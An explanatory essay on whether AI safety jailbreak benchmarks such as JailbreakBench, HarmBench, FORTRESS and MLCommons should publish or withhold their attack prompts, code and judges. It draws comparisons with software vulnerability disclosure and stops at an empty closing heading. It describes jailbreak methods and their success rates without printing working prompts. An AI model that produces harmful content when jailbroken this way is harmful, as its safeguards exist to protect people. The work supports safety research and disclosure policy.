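# Publishing, restricting and disclosing attack prompts in AI safety benchmarks

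## What an attack benchmark contains, and why publishing it is a choice

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get an answer it would normally refuse to give. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard collection of these attempts. An evaluation group runs the collection against several models and reports how often each one failed.

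Publishing a benchmark's test questions is usually good practice because it lets other people repeat the test. But the questions in a jailbreak benchmark are attacks, some of which work, and an attacker can use them as easily as a researcher can. Groups have made opposite choices about publishing attack material, meaning anything in a benchmark that an attacker could reuse. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) published its attack prompts and the answers they drew out, while *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withheld its prompts, templates and code.

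### One benchmark item, piece by piece

An item begins with a seed prompt, which is a harmful request stated plainly, such as "Explain how to [harmful act]." Testers often send it unchanged first, to learn whether the system refuses it without an attack. Then they apply an attack technique, such as role play, translation or encoding. The result is the attack prompt, which might have the shape "[framing text] [harmful request] [closing text]". Framing that stays the same across requests is a template. In other techniques, a program or a second language model writes a new attack prompt for each seed and may revise it after each of the system's replies.

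The system may refuse, give a harmful answer or respond with something in between. A judge, which is a model or a set of models, then labels the response safe or unsafe.

The example that Chao and colleagues print from JailbreakBench is a single record containing a plain request for a phishing email, the request's category, the attack prompt, the model's response, the number of queries made to the model, and a true-or-false verdict. Anyone who downloads the full record gets the request, the wording that got past the model's refusal, and the answer.

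The score for a whole benchmark is usually the attack success rate, the share of responses to attack prompts that the judge labels unsafe:

attack success rate = unsafe responses to attack prompts ÷ all judged responses to attack prompts

*HarmBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, uses the same ratio for each combination of attack, target model and harmful behaviour. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing and found this ratio in 66 of them.

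Attack success rate is less reliable than it looks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common version counts requests instead of responses, so a request scores as a success if any one of K attempts gets through. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts raise that chance to about 60% without any improvement in the attack itself.

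The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses, from two models under one attack, to eight judges, and got rates for each model ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model as clearly safer and another leaned the opposite way, while one author's hand labels showed hardly any difference. Nguyen and colleagues found a far wider gap for attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a judge that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. On one model, 31 of 50 responses had only translated the request back into English. Both studies used small, older models, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to current systems. But a published rate is of little use to a reader who knows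 neither the judge nor the number of attempts.

### What each part of a toolkit is good for

A full release contains much more than a list of prompts. JailbreakBench included 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on matching topics, the stored records, code for querying models, five defences, a judge and a public leaderboard. Some of these parts are much more useful to an attacker than others.

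| Component | What a researcher can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of harms and attack techniques | See what the test covers and what it leaves out | Get an overview of approaches, with no working example |
| Seed prompts | Put the same plain requests to other systems | Very little: anyone can state a harmful request |
| Templates | Check whether a weakness extends across many requests | Insert a new request and try again |
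| Generating code and configurations | Reproduce the attack and adapt it to new models and defences | Produce fresh attack prompts, including against systems outside the benchmark |
| Attack prompts | Rerun the exact test; train defences | Paste them into any system that is still vulnerable |
| Successful transcripts | Check the judge's labels by hand | Read the harmful answer without attacking anything |
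| Judge, with its instructions and cut-offs | Recompute the scores and look for labelling errors | Sort a large batch of attempts automatically |
| Results by system | Compare products; follow progress over time | Pick the weakest system and the most promising kind of attack |

How widely a template or attack prompt can be misused depends on two properties. The first is universality. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so whoever has it only needs to change the request. The second is transfer. An attack transfers if it was made for one model but also works on another. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that flaws in one AI system are often present in similar ones. However, Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original publications, partly because attacks tuned to one family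 of models did not always work on their wider set. An old prompt in a public archive may therefore no longer work, or it may still be dangerous, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Two reasons for secrecy

Evaluation groups give two reasons for holding material back, often together. One is misuse, because a published attack reduces the time and skill an attacker needs. The other is training to the test. If test items get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score rises whether or not its safeguards have improved. A developer can also teach a system to refuse the exact prompts in a public file without fixing the underlying weakness. Maple and colleagues extend the worry to the judge, since a developer who has the judge can tune a system to score well on it.

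Preventing misuse and keeping the test valid require hiding different things from different people, for different lengths of time. To prevent misuse, a group must keep attack prompts from attackers, but the developer of the failing system most needs to see them. To keep the test valid, the group must hide them from that developer. Seed prompts are of almost no use to an attacker, but there is good reason to hide them from someone who wants a better score. The risk of misuse fades once no system in use is vulnerable to the attack, while the risk of training to the test lasts until the group retires the item. Maple and colleagues try to meet both needs by telling developers about the general failure mechanism and the safety property it affects, while keeping the test items protected.

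Chao and colleagues offer their records as a first dataset for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This training is a defence if the model also resists attacks outside the dataset; otherwise it is contamination. Finding out which has happened requires a held-out set of test items that the developers being evaluated have not seen. So a group that wants its attacks used as training data still has a reason to withhold some of them.

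### How software security handles the question

Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a product that let an attacker do something the product should not allow. The product's vendor can remove such a flaw with an update called a patch. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists the main schools of thought. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, with little or no warning to the vendor, so users learn of the danger and can demand a fix. Under no disclosure, the details stay private, sometimes because of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to share what they learn or find. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, and they publish together on an agreed date, usually without the demonstration. The period of silence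 before that date is called an embargo.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as a go-between since 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). It forwards reports to the affected vendors, negotiates dates and publishes notices. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default deadline of 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The policy's reason for having a deadline is that finders who see no credible route to publication often go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

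The better-known limit is 90 days, used by Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Vendors did better with a deadline. Of 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. From 2021 the team also waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details, so that users had time to install it.

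That custom is now changing. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of the extra 30 days, arguing that language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the 90-day limit will also drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that these limits cover flaws that Anthropic reports to other vendors. They do not cover jailbreaks that outsiders find in Anthropic's own models.

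### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

A software flaw normally has an owner, but a jailbreak that transfers may affect several developers at once, along with every firm that has built a product on their models. CERT/CC met an early form of this problem with a weakness common to all classifiers trained by one standard method. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Conventional security has similarly hard cases, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which Project Zero waited 216 days to publish. But a longer embargo with more parties has drawbacks, and Project Zero reports more risk of leaks and slower patching when vendors share reports under embargo.

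A jailbreak may also have no complete fix, unlike a software bug, which a programmer can remove by correcting the faulty lines. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a reworded attack may get past either. People disagree about how serious this problem is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote Google's position that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and respond that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

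It is hard even to say when a jailbreak is fixed, because a model may respond unsafely to the same request only some of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, a hundred times with no attack applied. Their stricter judge found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests, though some of the output was incoherent. Testing each request only once could miss these failures. Longpre and Appel, who want a shared system for reporting AI flaws, therefore recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears.

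A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix it for every user. If the weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public, there are copies on machines the developer does not control, and nobody can patch them all centrally. Maple and colleagues count this among the reasons for caution. An embargo gives the developer time to improve the next version, but it does not protect the copies already released.

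Project Zero releases demonstration code partly because an attacker would usually need to do substantial further work to turn it into a usable attack. This standard defence of publication applies poorly to attack prompts, which can be usable as they stand.

A bug report describes one defect to the people who can repair it, whereas a benchmark, as Maple and colleagues observe, makes public claims about how systems compare. A developer with a poor grade has reason to ask for the prompts behind it, and so does a customer who is about to rely on a good grade. Giving developers advance notice is also awkward, because it gives them time to tune their systems to the test as well as to repair weaknesses.

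### Four positions

Supporters of open release would publish the prompts, code and judge, so that anyone can check the results and build defences on them. Supporters of withholding would publish methods and summary results but keep the attack material private, because nobody can take it back once it is public. Tiered release makes some of a benchmark's contents open to everyone and the rest available only to people who apply, identify themselves or accept terms. Time-limited disclosure means telling the affected developers first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period.

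## The case for publishing attack prompts and code

Groups that publish attack material mostly accept that someone may misuse it. They argue that publishing does more good than harm, and Chao and colleagues expected JailbreakBench to be "a net positive for the community". Put together from several groups' statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can check a result they cannot rerun, and rerunning it takes the prompts and the code.
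2. Developers need real attacks to train their defences on and to test them against.
3. Attack success rates are comparable only if everyone uses the same attacks, settings and judge.
4. Secrecy protects the reputations of companies whose safeguards are weak.
5. Determined attackers already have the methods, so publishing gives them little.

Therefore, groups should publish their attack prompts and code. Most of the disagreement is over whether attackers already have the methods. If they don't, publishing could enable attacks by many people who could not otherwise carry them out, and the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh that harm.

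### How strong the benefits are

Chao and colleagues complained that researchers could not reproduce much of the earlier work on jailbreaks, because some authors had withheld their prompts or code and others had tested commercial models that kept changing. Publishing the prompts solves only part of this problem, since a commercial model may change while keeping the same name. JailbreakBench also stores the models' answers, so people can still check how those answers were judged after a model has changed.

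*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 272 studies and ran 20 attacks on 11 models, shows why the models' answers matter. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but to only 24.8% on average when an attack disguised them. In some of the transcripts, the model had failed to work out what the disguised request was and returned nothing. A reader who saw only the success rate could not have distinguished this from strong resistance to jailbreaks.

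Good evidence also supports the argument about comparable scores. *HarmBench* found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Changing only the maximum length of a model's answer moved some success rates by up to 30%, which made comparisons between papers "effectively meaningless". Shared prompts would not have fixed this without shared settings. When Hong and colleagues ran one attack on one model, the success rate ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which of four helper models wrote the attack prompts.

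Research on defences is a reason to publish attack code as well as prompts. HarmBench built automated attacks into a model's safety training and reported better resistance to a leading attack of the time than earlier defences had achieved. Chao and colleagues warn that replaying stored prompts against a new defence gives only a lower bound on how often it can fail, since a real attacker would adapt to the defence. Testing a defence properly therefore requires the code that writes new attacks, though that code is also among the most useful things a benchmark could give an attacker.

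The argument about reputations, which comes from advocates of full disclosure in software security, has the least support. Hong and colleagues make a similar point when they list "scrutiny of misleading safety measurements" among the benefits of their release. But a measurement can mislead because of an honest mistake, as with Ministral-8B, so a misleading measurement does not show that a company has used secrecy to hide a bad result. Publishing a score that names a company also puts pressure on it, even without the prompts.

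### Zou and colleagues, 2023

Before 2023, people devised most jailbreaks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process. Their program searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They found such strings using small open models, then tried them on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% on Claude.

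"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) gives three reasons for disclosing the research "in full": the techniques were "straightforward to implement", similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would eventually find them. The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and then released the code. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, they thought the direct extra harm would be small "for the time being", but they expected the risks to grow as more people used language models and as the models began to act on their own. Their argument was therefore partly a judgement about the models of 2023, and it does not automatically apply to later ones.

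Zou and colleagues disclosed almost everything, but they avoided quoting whole attack strings to limit harm. They also expected their printed examples to stop working now that the companies knew about them. They were less careful with the code, even though it can produce new strings.

Other researchers have since made the attack a standard one to test. Chao and colleagues measured success rates of 80% on Vicuna, a small open chatbot, 47% on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and 3% on Llama 2. They attributed the drop from earlier figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Hong and colleagues measured an average success rate of 8.2% across five open models.

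The last figure is low, but it is poor evidence that the models had become safer or that publication led developers to repair the weakness. The same five models gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the requests when no attack was used. In this set-up, the added text seems mostly to have interfered with the request.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench, 2024

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, several universities and Microsoft released HarmBench in February 2024. It contained 510 harmful behaviours, and they used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They published the code first and the attack prompts later that month.

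Other researchers have since found problems in the released material. Chao and colleagues tested HarmBench's judge on 300 examples that people had labelled. It agreed with the human majority 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a judge based on GPT-4, and it wrongly flagged many harmless examples. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes the judge's agreement with people as "comparable to GPT-4". Because the judge is public, anyone can test which description is right for their own data. Hong and colleagues traced 21 archived attack prompts to a version of one attack's code that HarmBench's developers later corrected. These cases are good evidence for the first premise, because outsiders needed the files to find the errors.

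JailbreakBench, released in April 2024, made publishing prompts part of its leaderboard. Researchers who enter an attack submit its prompts. The organisers may then inspect the prompts by hand and flag entries in which the judge has counted many harmless answers as successes.

Chao and colleagues shared their prompts and results with leading AI companies before publication. They defended the release by arguing that the code for most attacks was already public, that most of the information in the answers was available through search engines, and that training on attack prompts was a promising way to make models safer.

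The point about search engines applies to the answers in the file, which cover a fixed set of 100 requests, but not to a template, which can be used with other requests. It also does not apply to every benchmark. HarmBench's developers deliberately included many requests that are hard to answer with a search engine, because a language model's help adds most there.

Within two months of JailbreakBench's first version, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using its prompts, judge instructions and requests. Hong and colleagues drew 37 of their 100 test requests from JailbreakBench and 27 from HarmBench, so both have remained shared reference points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the case for release.

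One of the attacks in JailbreakBench is a handwritten template from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared jailbreaks. It worked on 90% of the requests with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI probably blocked the template because it was so popular. If so, publicity led OpenAI to fix its models, but that didn't help people running Vicuna.

### What groups have released since 2025

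One of the largest releases is JailbreakDB, in which Hong and colleagues bring together 445,752 harmful prompts from 48 sources. They also published 166,200 records of how models answered harmful requests, with the judges' labels and the settings of each run. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that the material could "lower the barrier to bypassing safeguards", but consider the release justified because it allows reproducible comparisons and tests of defences, and lets people examine misleading safety claims. They do not estimate how large the benefit or the risk is.

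JailbreakDB consists of prompts that other people had already published, so it adds danger mostly by giving attackers one labelled collection of what was previously scattered across dozens. Hong and colleagues paraphrase harmful examples in the paper as a precaution, but this does little because they also give identifiers that lead to the originals in the public dataset.

It is harder to argue that attackers already have the material when the attacks are newly written. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 500 attack prompts about weapons, political violence, terrorism and crime in *FORTRESS*. Each prompt comes with a harmless counterpart, to catch models that refuse too much, and four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. In March and April 2025, experienced testers for Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, probed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,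 Meta and other developers. The testers then wrote the final prompts, and a second expert reviewed each one.

These prompts worked on models in use at the time. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66.29 and DeepSeek-R1 78.05. Knight and colleagues said they published the set to give policymakers and researchers a clear understanding of the risks. They also keep a private set for later release, to prevent contamination.

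### Publishing a request is different from publishing an attack

*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is a public set of 179 requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. It contains only seed prompts and no jailbreak techniques, though it sounds more dangerous than FORTRESS.

Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted requests that no public chatbot should answer, however someone words them. Older benchmarks include debatable cases, such as medical advice, and requests that become acceptable after a small change of wording. An attack that rewords such a request can look very effective without producing anything a model should refuse to provide. In the team's tests, many jailbreaks that seemed strong on older benchmarks were much less useful for extracting clearly harmful information, though the announcement gives no figures. The team released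 the requests as a starting point and encouraged others to build larger sets.

Hollinsworth and colleagues produced the list by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet which requests a model should refuse and then asking it for examples. An attacker with a chatbot could try the same.

Hong and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to each model, first plainly and then with different attacks. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests, but to 41.8% under the most successful of 16 attacks. The figure rose from 1% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 12% to 94% for GPT-4.1. It rose less for Ministral-8B, from 55.2% to 71%. So a published technique helps an attacker who wants to use a well-defended model more than one who is content with a weak model that anyone can download.

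Publishing ClearHarm is therefore not a precedent for publishing attacks. A FORTRESS prompt contains a technique, but an attacker has to adapt it to make a different request. The code from Zou and colleagues is more general because it can search for strings that work across many requests. A group could accept the case for publishing ClearHarm and still withhold the other two. It could also divide JailbreakDB this way, using the column that marks which prompts use a jailbreak technique and which are plain requests.

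### The objection that release cannot be undone

Publishing attack prompts cannot be undone, while a group that withholds them can still publish later. Jailbreak Chat went offline, but its best-known template remains in JailbreakBench. Prompts from HarmBench's first archive also appear in JailbreakDB. The risk of publishing an attack therefore depends partly on models that do not exist yet. If an old attack works on a more capable model, the answer may be more dangerous than any its publishers saw.

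One reply is that attacks go out of date. Zou and colleagues expected their printed examples to stop working, and the failure of the Jailbreak Chat template on GPT-4 is consistent with this. But the reply is weaker for open models, which nobody can update centrally, and for code that writes new attacks. Zou and colleagues were also unsure whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

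A better argument for publishing is that keeping a method secret only delays attackers, because someone else will find it. This is convincing for JailbreakDB, whose prompts were already public, and fairly convincing for Zou and colleagues, who built on known techniques. It is least convincing for FORTRESS, because Knight and colleagues write that an expert tester may spend hours finding a single vulnerability. Attackers might well be able to write similar prompts, but publishing 500 finished ones saves them the work. We need evidence to judge whether this helps attackers more than the prompts help defenders.

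Supporters of openness can also answer that waiting delays defenses, because developers cannot train on attacks they have never seen. Sending the prompts privately to the affected developers would meet much of this need. Zou and colleagues and Chao and colleagues both contacted companies before they published. Private sharing helps independent researchers much less, because they would still have to take the published scores on trust. Independent checking is therefore the hardest of the claimed benefits to get without publishing.

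## The case for withholding attack material from the public

Nobody can take back a published prompt, so supporters of withholding would share attack material only with identified people who have a use for it. Developers can repair systems and auditors can check scores without the prompts being public.

Maple and colleagues set out a detailed policy for withholding attack material in MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that develops open benchmarks, so secrecy departs from its usual practice. In a post on its work with standards bodies, MLCommons says it was founded on the belief that open collaboration and transparent measurement make AI better for everyone.

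### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps

Maple and colleagues sent 264 plain harmful requests to eight open models, then sent the same requests rewritten using jailbreak techniques. They decide separately how openly to release each part of the benchmark, and reject making everything open by default.

| Part | What everyone can see | What MLCommons keeps for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
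| Attacks | The taxonomy of attack types and the method of selection | Which attacks it used, with their templates, code and settings |
| Attack prompts | The number of plain requests and the harms they cover | The finished prompts, and which attack went with which request |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their instructions, the cut-offs and the way it combines verdicts |
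| Responses | Totals only | Full records of prompts and responses, with human labels and scores |
| Scores for each system | An overall grade and a resilience gap | Scores for each type of harm and each type of attack |
| Scores pooled across systems | Results by type of harm and by type of attack | The records behind them |

The resilience gap is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. A system that answers safely 95% of the time without an attack and 80% of the time with one has a gap of 15 percentage points.

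The taxonomy divides attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. Readers can see from it that the benchmark includes role-play attacks, but not which ones MLCommons used or how it worded them.

Maple and colleagues took all of these attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find them too. For each attack, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 practice requests and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. Attackers could not find this selection elsewhere, and publishing it would save them the trial and error.

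That saving is the marginal uplift, meaning what a publication adds to what an attacker could already do or find. Maple and colleagues similarly distinguish information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They do not estimate how much their own shortlist would save an attacker, and the saving may be small for attacks already in the literature.

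The risk that developers will train their models on the test prompts is a stronger reason for secrecy here. MLCommons has already published the set that the plain requests come from, so the attacks are the only part of the test prompts that developers have not had the chance to train on.

MLCommons has become more open about results while keeping the attacks secret. In its FAQ for version 0.5, the 2025 release, MLCommons said that the results were anonymous and that it withheld attack strings "following cybersecurity norms". Those norms are a weak justification on their own, since many security researchers publish technical details once a deadline has passed. With version 1.0, MLCommons named the systems it tested and gave its own reasons for withholding the attacks.

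### Judging by the worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. They therefore judged each part of the benchmark, including the results, by the worst harm that could realistically follow and not by the harm that would typically follow. For each type of harm, they considered six things:

- **Severity:** how bad the outcome would be.
- **Scale:** how many people it could affect.
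- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could contain or undo it.
- **Lawful purpose:** whether the content has any legitimate use.
- **The attacker's bottleneck:** whether attackers are short of information or of material resources.
- **Likely actors:** how sophisticated the people who might act on it are.

The risk of publishing a text benchmark depends heavily on what attackers lack. A prompt that extracts instructions from a chatbot adds little if attackers already know what to do but cannot get the materials, but it could remove the main obstacle if they lack knowledge. How to account for attackers' sophistication is less clear. Experts can do more damage with a hint, but novices gain more from a finished prompt, and Maple and colleagues do not explain which should weigh more.

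They also list features of the weakness itself that should affect a decision, including whether the attack transfers to other models, whether attackers can use it at scale and whether developers can patch it.

The worst case matters because typical harm can be a poor guide. Nearly everyone who downloads a file of jailbreaks may do nothing serious with it, while one person does something catastrophic. An expected-harm calculation would include that person, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability it would need.

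Taken alone, though, this rule would forbid almost any publication about weapons, because someone can always describe a terrible outcome. It depends heavily on the word "realistic", for which Maple and colleagues set no threshold. The rule also leaves out the harm secrecy can do. If a weakness goes unrepaired because outside researchers never saw it, the damage may be just as permanent. In practice, they also consider the benefits of publishing, which led them to treat two of the gravest types of harm differently.

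### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

Maple and colleagues gave equal scrutiny to indiscriminate weapons, such as biological and chemical ones, and to child sexual exploitation. For weapons, they worried that the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and that attackers are held back by a lack of specialised knowledge. They expect never to publish anything more detailed than a score pooled across all the systems in a benchmark.

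Maple and colleagues expect to publish each system's scores for child sexual exploitation in future releases, although this is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, which might seem a reason for even greater secrecy. Child-safety experts had told them that these scores would be valuable to organisations that respond to such exploitation.

This makes sense because the content has no legitimate use, while a score contains none of it and specific organisations want to know which systems fail. Publishing the score still carries some risk, since it could direct an offender to the weakest system. MLCommons evidently thinks the benefit is worth that risk for child sexual exploitation but not for weapons.

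FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, made the opposite choice about weapons. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such a ranking can help a company choose a model, but it can also help an attacker find the cheapest target. It helps an attacker less if they could easily find the weakest model by trying them all, which might not be very hard for the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark, since anyone can download them. A score alone also gives an attacker much less than a working prompt does. MLCommons's caution about weapons scores is therefore difficult to justify by the typical harm, and depends on how bad the worst case would be.

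Version 1.0 does not report any system's score for individual types of harm, including defamation and copyright infringement. MLCommons agreed with a member organisation's suggestion to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. It cannot yet calculate meaningful margins because the judge makes too many mistakes and there are too few requests for each type of harm. A missing score therefore does not show that MLCommons considers the score dangerous.

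### Notice to developers and outside advice

MLCommons gave the developers of the tested models 14 days' notice. It followed version 0.3 of its benchmarking policy, dated June 2026, for the notice, the conditions under which a developer may decline publication, and the naming of withheld systems. For the models in this release, a developer could decline only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

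When MLCommons announced the original policy for AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which the jailbreak benchmark builds, it described balancing notice and a practice test for developers against its aim to keep testing as many current systems as it could. A long notice period or a general right of refusal would make that testing harder. Fourteen days is much shorter than the usual embargo on a software flaw, but developers did not need time to repair their models first because MLCommons was not about to publish the attacks.

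The need for secrecy also limited which models MLCommons tested. Sending a secret prompt to a company's servers gives the company a copy. Maple and colleagues left out closed commercial models partly to control who retained the prompts, and partly because some companies' terms may forbid adversarial testing. The first release therefore has no results for the commercial chatbots that many people use, although MLCommons plans to add closed systems later.

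Before publication, MLCommons showed its preliminary results and disclosure plan to members of its working group and outside experts. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the part of the plan that covered child sexual exploitation. Maple and colleagues warn that findings meant for developers can show attackers which systems are vulnerable and which kinds of attack work. They support this warning by citing *The patch model is breaking*, a June 2026 MLCommons post about disclosure.

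MLCommons is also trying to influence international practice. It took part in a joint expert contribution to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned specification for testing AI systems that take text prompts and generate text. The contribution covered responsible disclosure. According to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, Singapore proposed the specification, which focuses on benchmarking and adversarial testing. DIN, the German standards body, gives the project's start date as September 2025 in *Artificial intelligence*.

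The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists this document as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group, so nobody can yet cite it as a rule on disclosure. Its summary covers test methods, interpreting results and good documentation, but does not mention what testers should withhold. The final text may or may not include what MLCommons and the other experts proposed.

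### Scale AI's private prompts

The argument for secrecy is stronger when the attacks are new. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* introduced a leaderboard that ranked models on 1,000 handwritten prompts. Ten full-time testers wrote them, and in 91.5% of cases they started from scratch without a particular model in mind. The team also develops its own jailbreaks, and Scale AI says most of them "are available nowhere else".

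Scale AI holds the prompts and runs the test. Its testers also judge the answers, and three safety specialists must agree before an answer counts as highly harmful. The public sees the ranking, the definitions of harm and a general description of the prompts.

Scale AI also measured how well each attack tactic worked against each model. It shared these figures directly with the developers but not with the public, because they could help adversaries understand each model's vulnerabilities. MLCommons withholds the same kind of result by pooling its attack scores across systems. Developers in Scale AI's test learned which tactics their own models were weak against, which gave them a better idea of what to repair and how to raise their scores on the next test.

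Scale AI has since marked the leaderboard as deprecated, so keeping the prompts secret would now serve mainly to prevent misuse.

Researchers at the company have been more open with other collections. They published 500 of the more than 1,010 prompts in FORTRESS. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) released 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations for non-commercial research, to people who apply for access. They first removed all the models' answers and any jailbreak that might contain sensitive information.

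Li and colleagues argued that the remaining prompts added little risk because many other handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. This argument is less convincing for the guide to jailbreak tactics that they released with the prompts, because Scale AI had developed those tactics over dozens of commercial testing projects and an attacker could not simply have collected them from public forums.

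### Tests of dangerous biological knowledge

Li and colleagues also had lawyers check their release against United States export controls, which restrict the transfer abroad of certain weapons-related goods and technical information. Their testers had extracted biological knowledge with possible weapons uses from models that had supposedly unlearned it. The law may require some material of this kind to be withheld.

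Several restricted benchmarks in biology contain no jailbreaks. Knight and colleagues point out that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measure what a model knows about subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, not how well its safeguards resist misuse. An attacker could gain expertise from the questions in such a test, and especially from the answer key.

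Developers have restricted these tests to different degrees. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its partners have not publicly released the VCT's questions on practical laboratory virology. WMDP's multiple-choice questions are public, but its developers first removed sensitive material to prevent misuse. FutureHouse, a research organisation, published most of LAB-Bench, a test of practical skills in biological research, and held back the rest mainly to detect contamination rather than to prevent misuse.

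Dangerous knowledge also has to stay secret longer than jailbreaks. An embargo that ends when developers fix their models can work for jailbreaks, but not for an answer key to laboratory problems, because the answers stay correct however good the safeguards become.

### Withholding by small teams

A researcher working alone can also withhold attack material, but can easily withhold the wrong part. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three commercial models in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds and jailbroke them in four of the conversations. He withheld his attack prompts and the descriptions of two of his five harmful objectives. Yet he lists among his releases the conversation logs, the code and the large language model he had trained to write jailbreaks.

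Someone with the attacker model could generate new attack prompts for their own objectives, so the model is more useful to an attacker than the prompts Owiredu-Ashley withheld. The logs may also reveal some of those prompts, because his software records the attacker's prompt in each round, and he would have to remove those entries before release. He also describes in ordinary language the pretexts that worked. When an attack consists of a simple pretext, a one-sentence description may be almost as useful as the exact wording.

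His experience also suggests how much releasing the attacker model would help attackers. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of his requests to write attacks, so an attacker cannot always use an ordinary chatbot instead. But training the attacker model took about ten hours on one high-end processor. Releasing it therefore saves a skilled attacker a modest amount of work and gives an unskilled one a tool they might never have managed to build.

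In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more sensible choice about what to publish. They trained a smaller model to generate attack prompts for chosen combinations of harm, setting and technique, and evaluated 46 models from 13 families. They released their code and overall results but withheld the generated prompts, the attack records and the trained models.

This protection is only partial. Wu and colleagues report training the generator on about 100,000 examples from public jailbreak collections, starting from a model that anyone can download, so a capable team could probably build something similar. Withholding the finished model will still stop some attackers, because building their own takes time, skill and computing power.

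### Does secrecy protect weak work?

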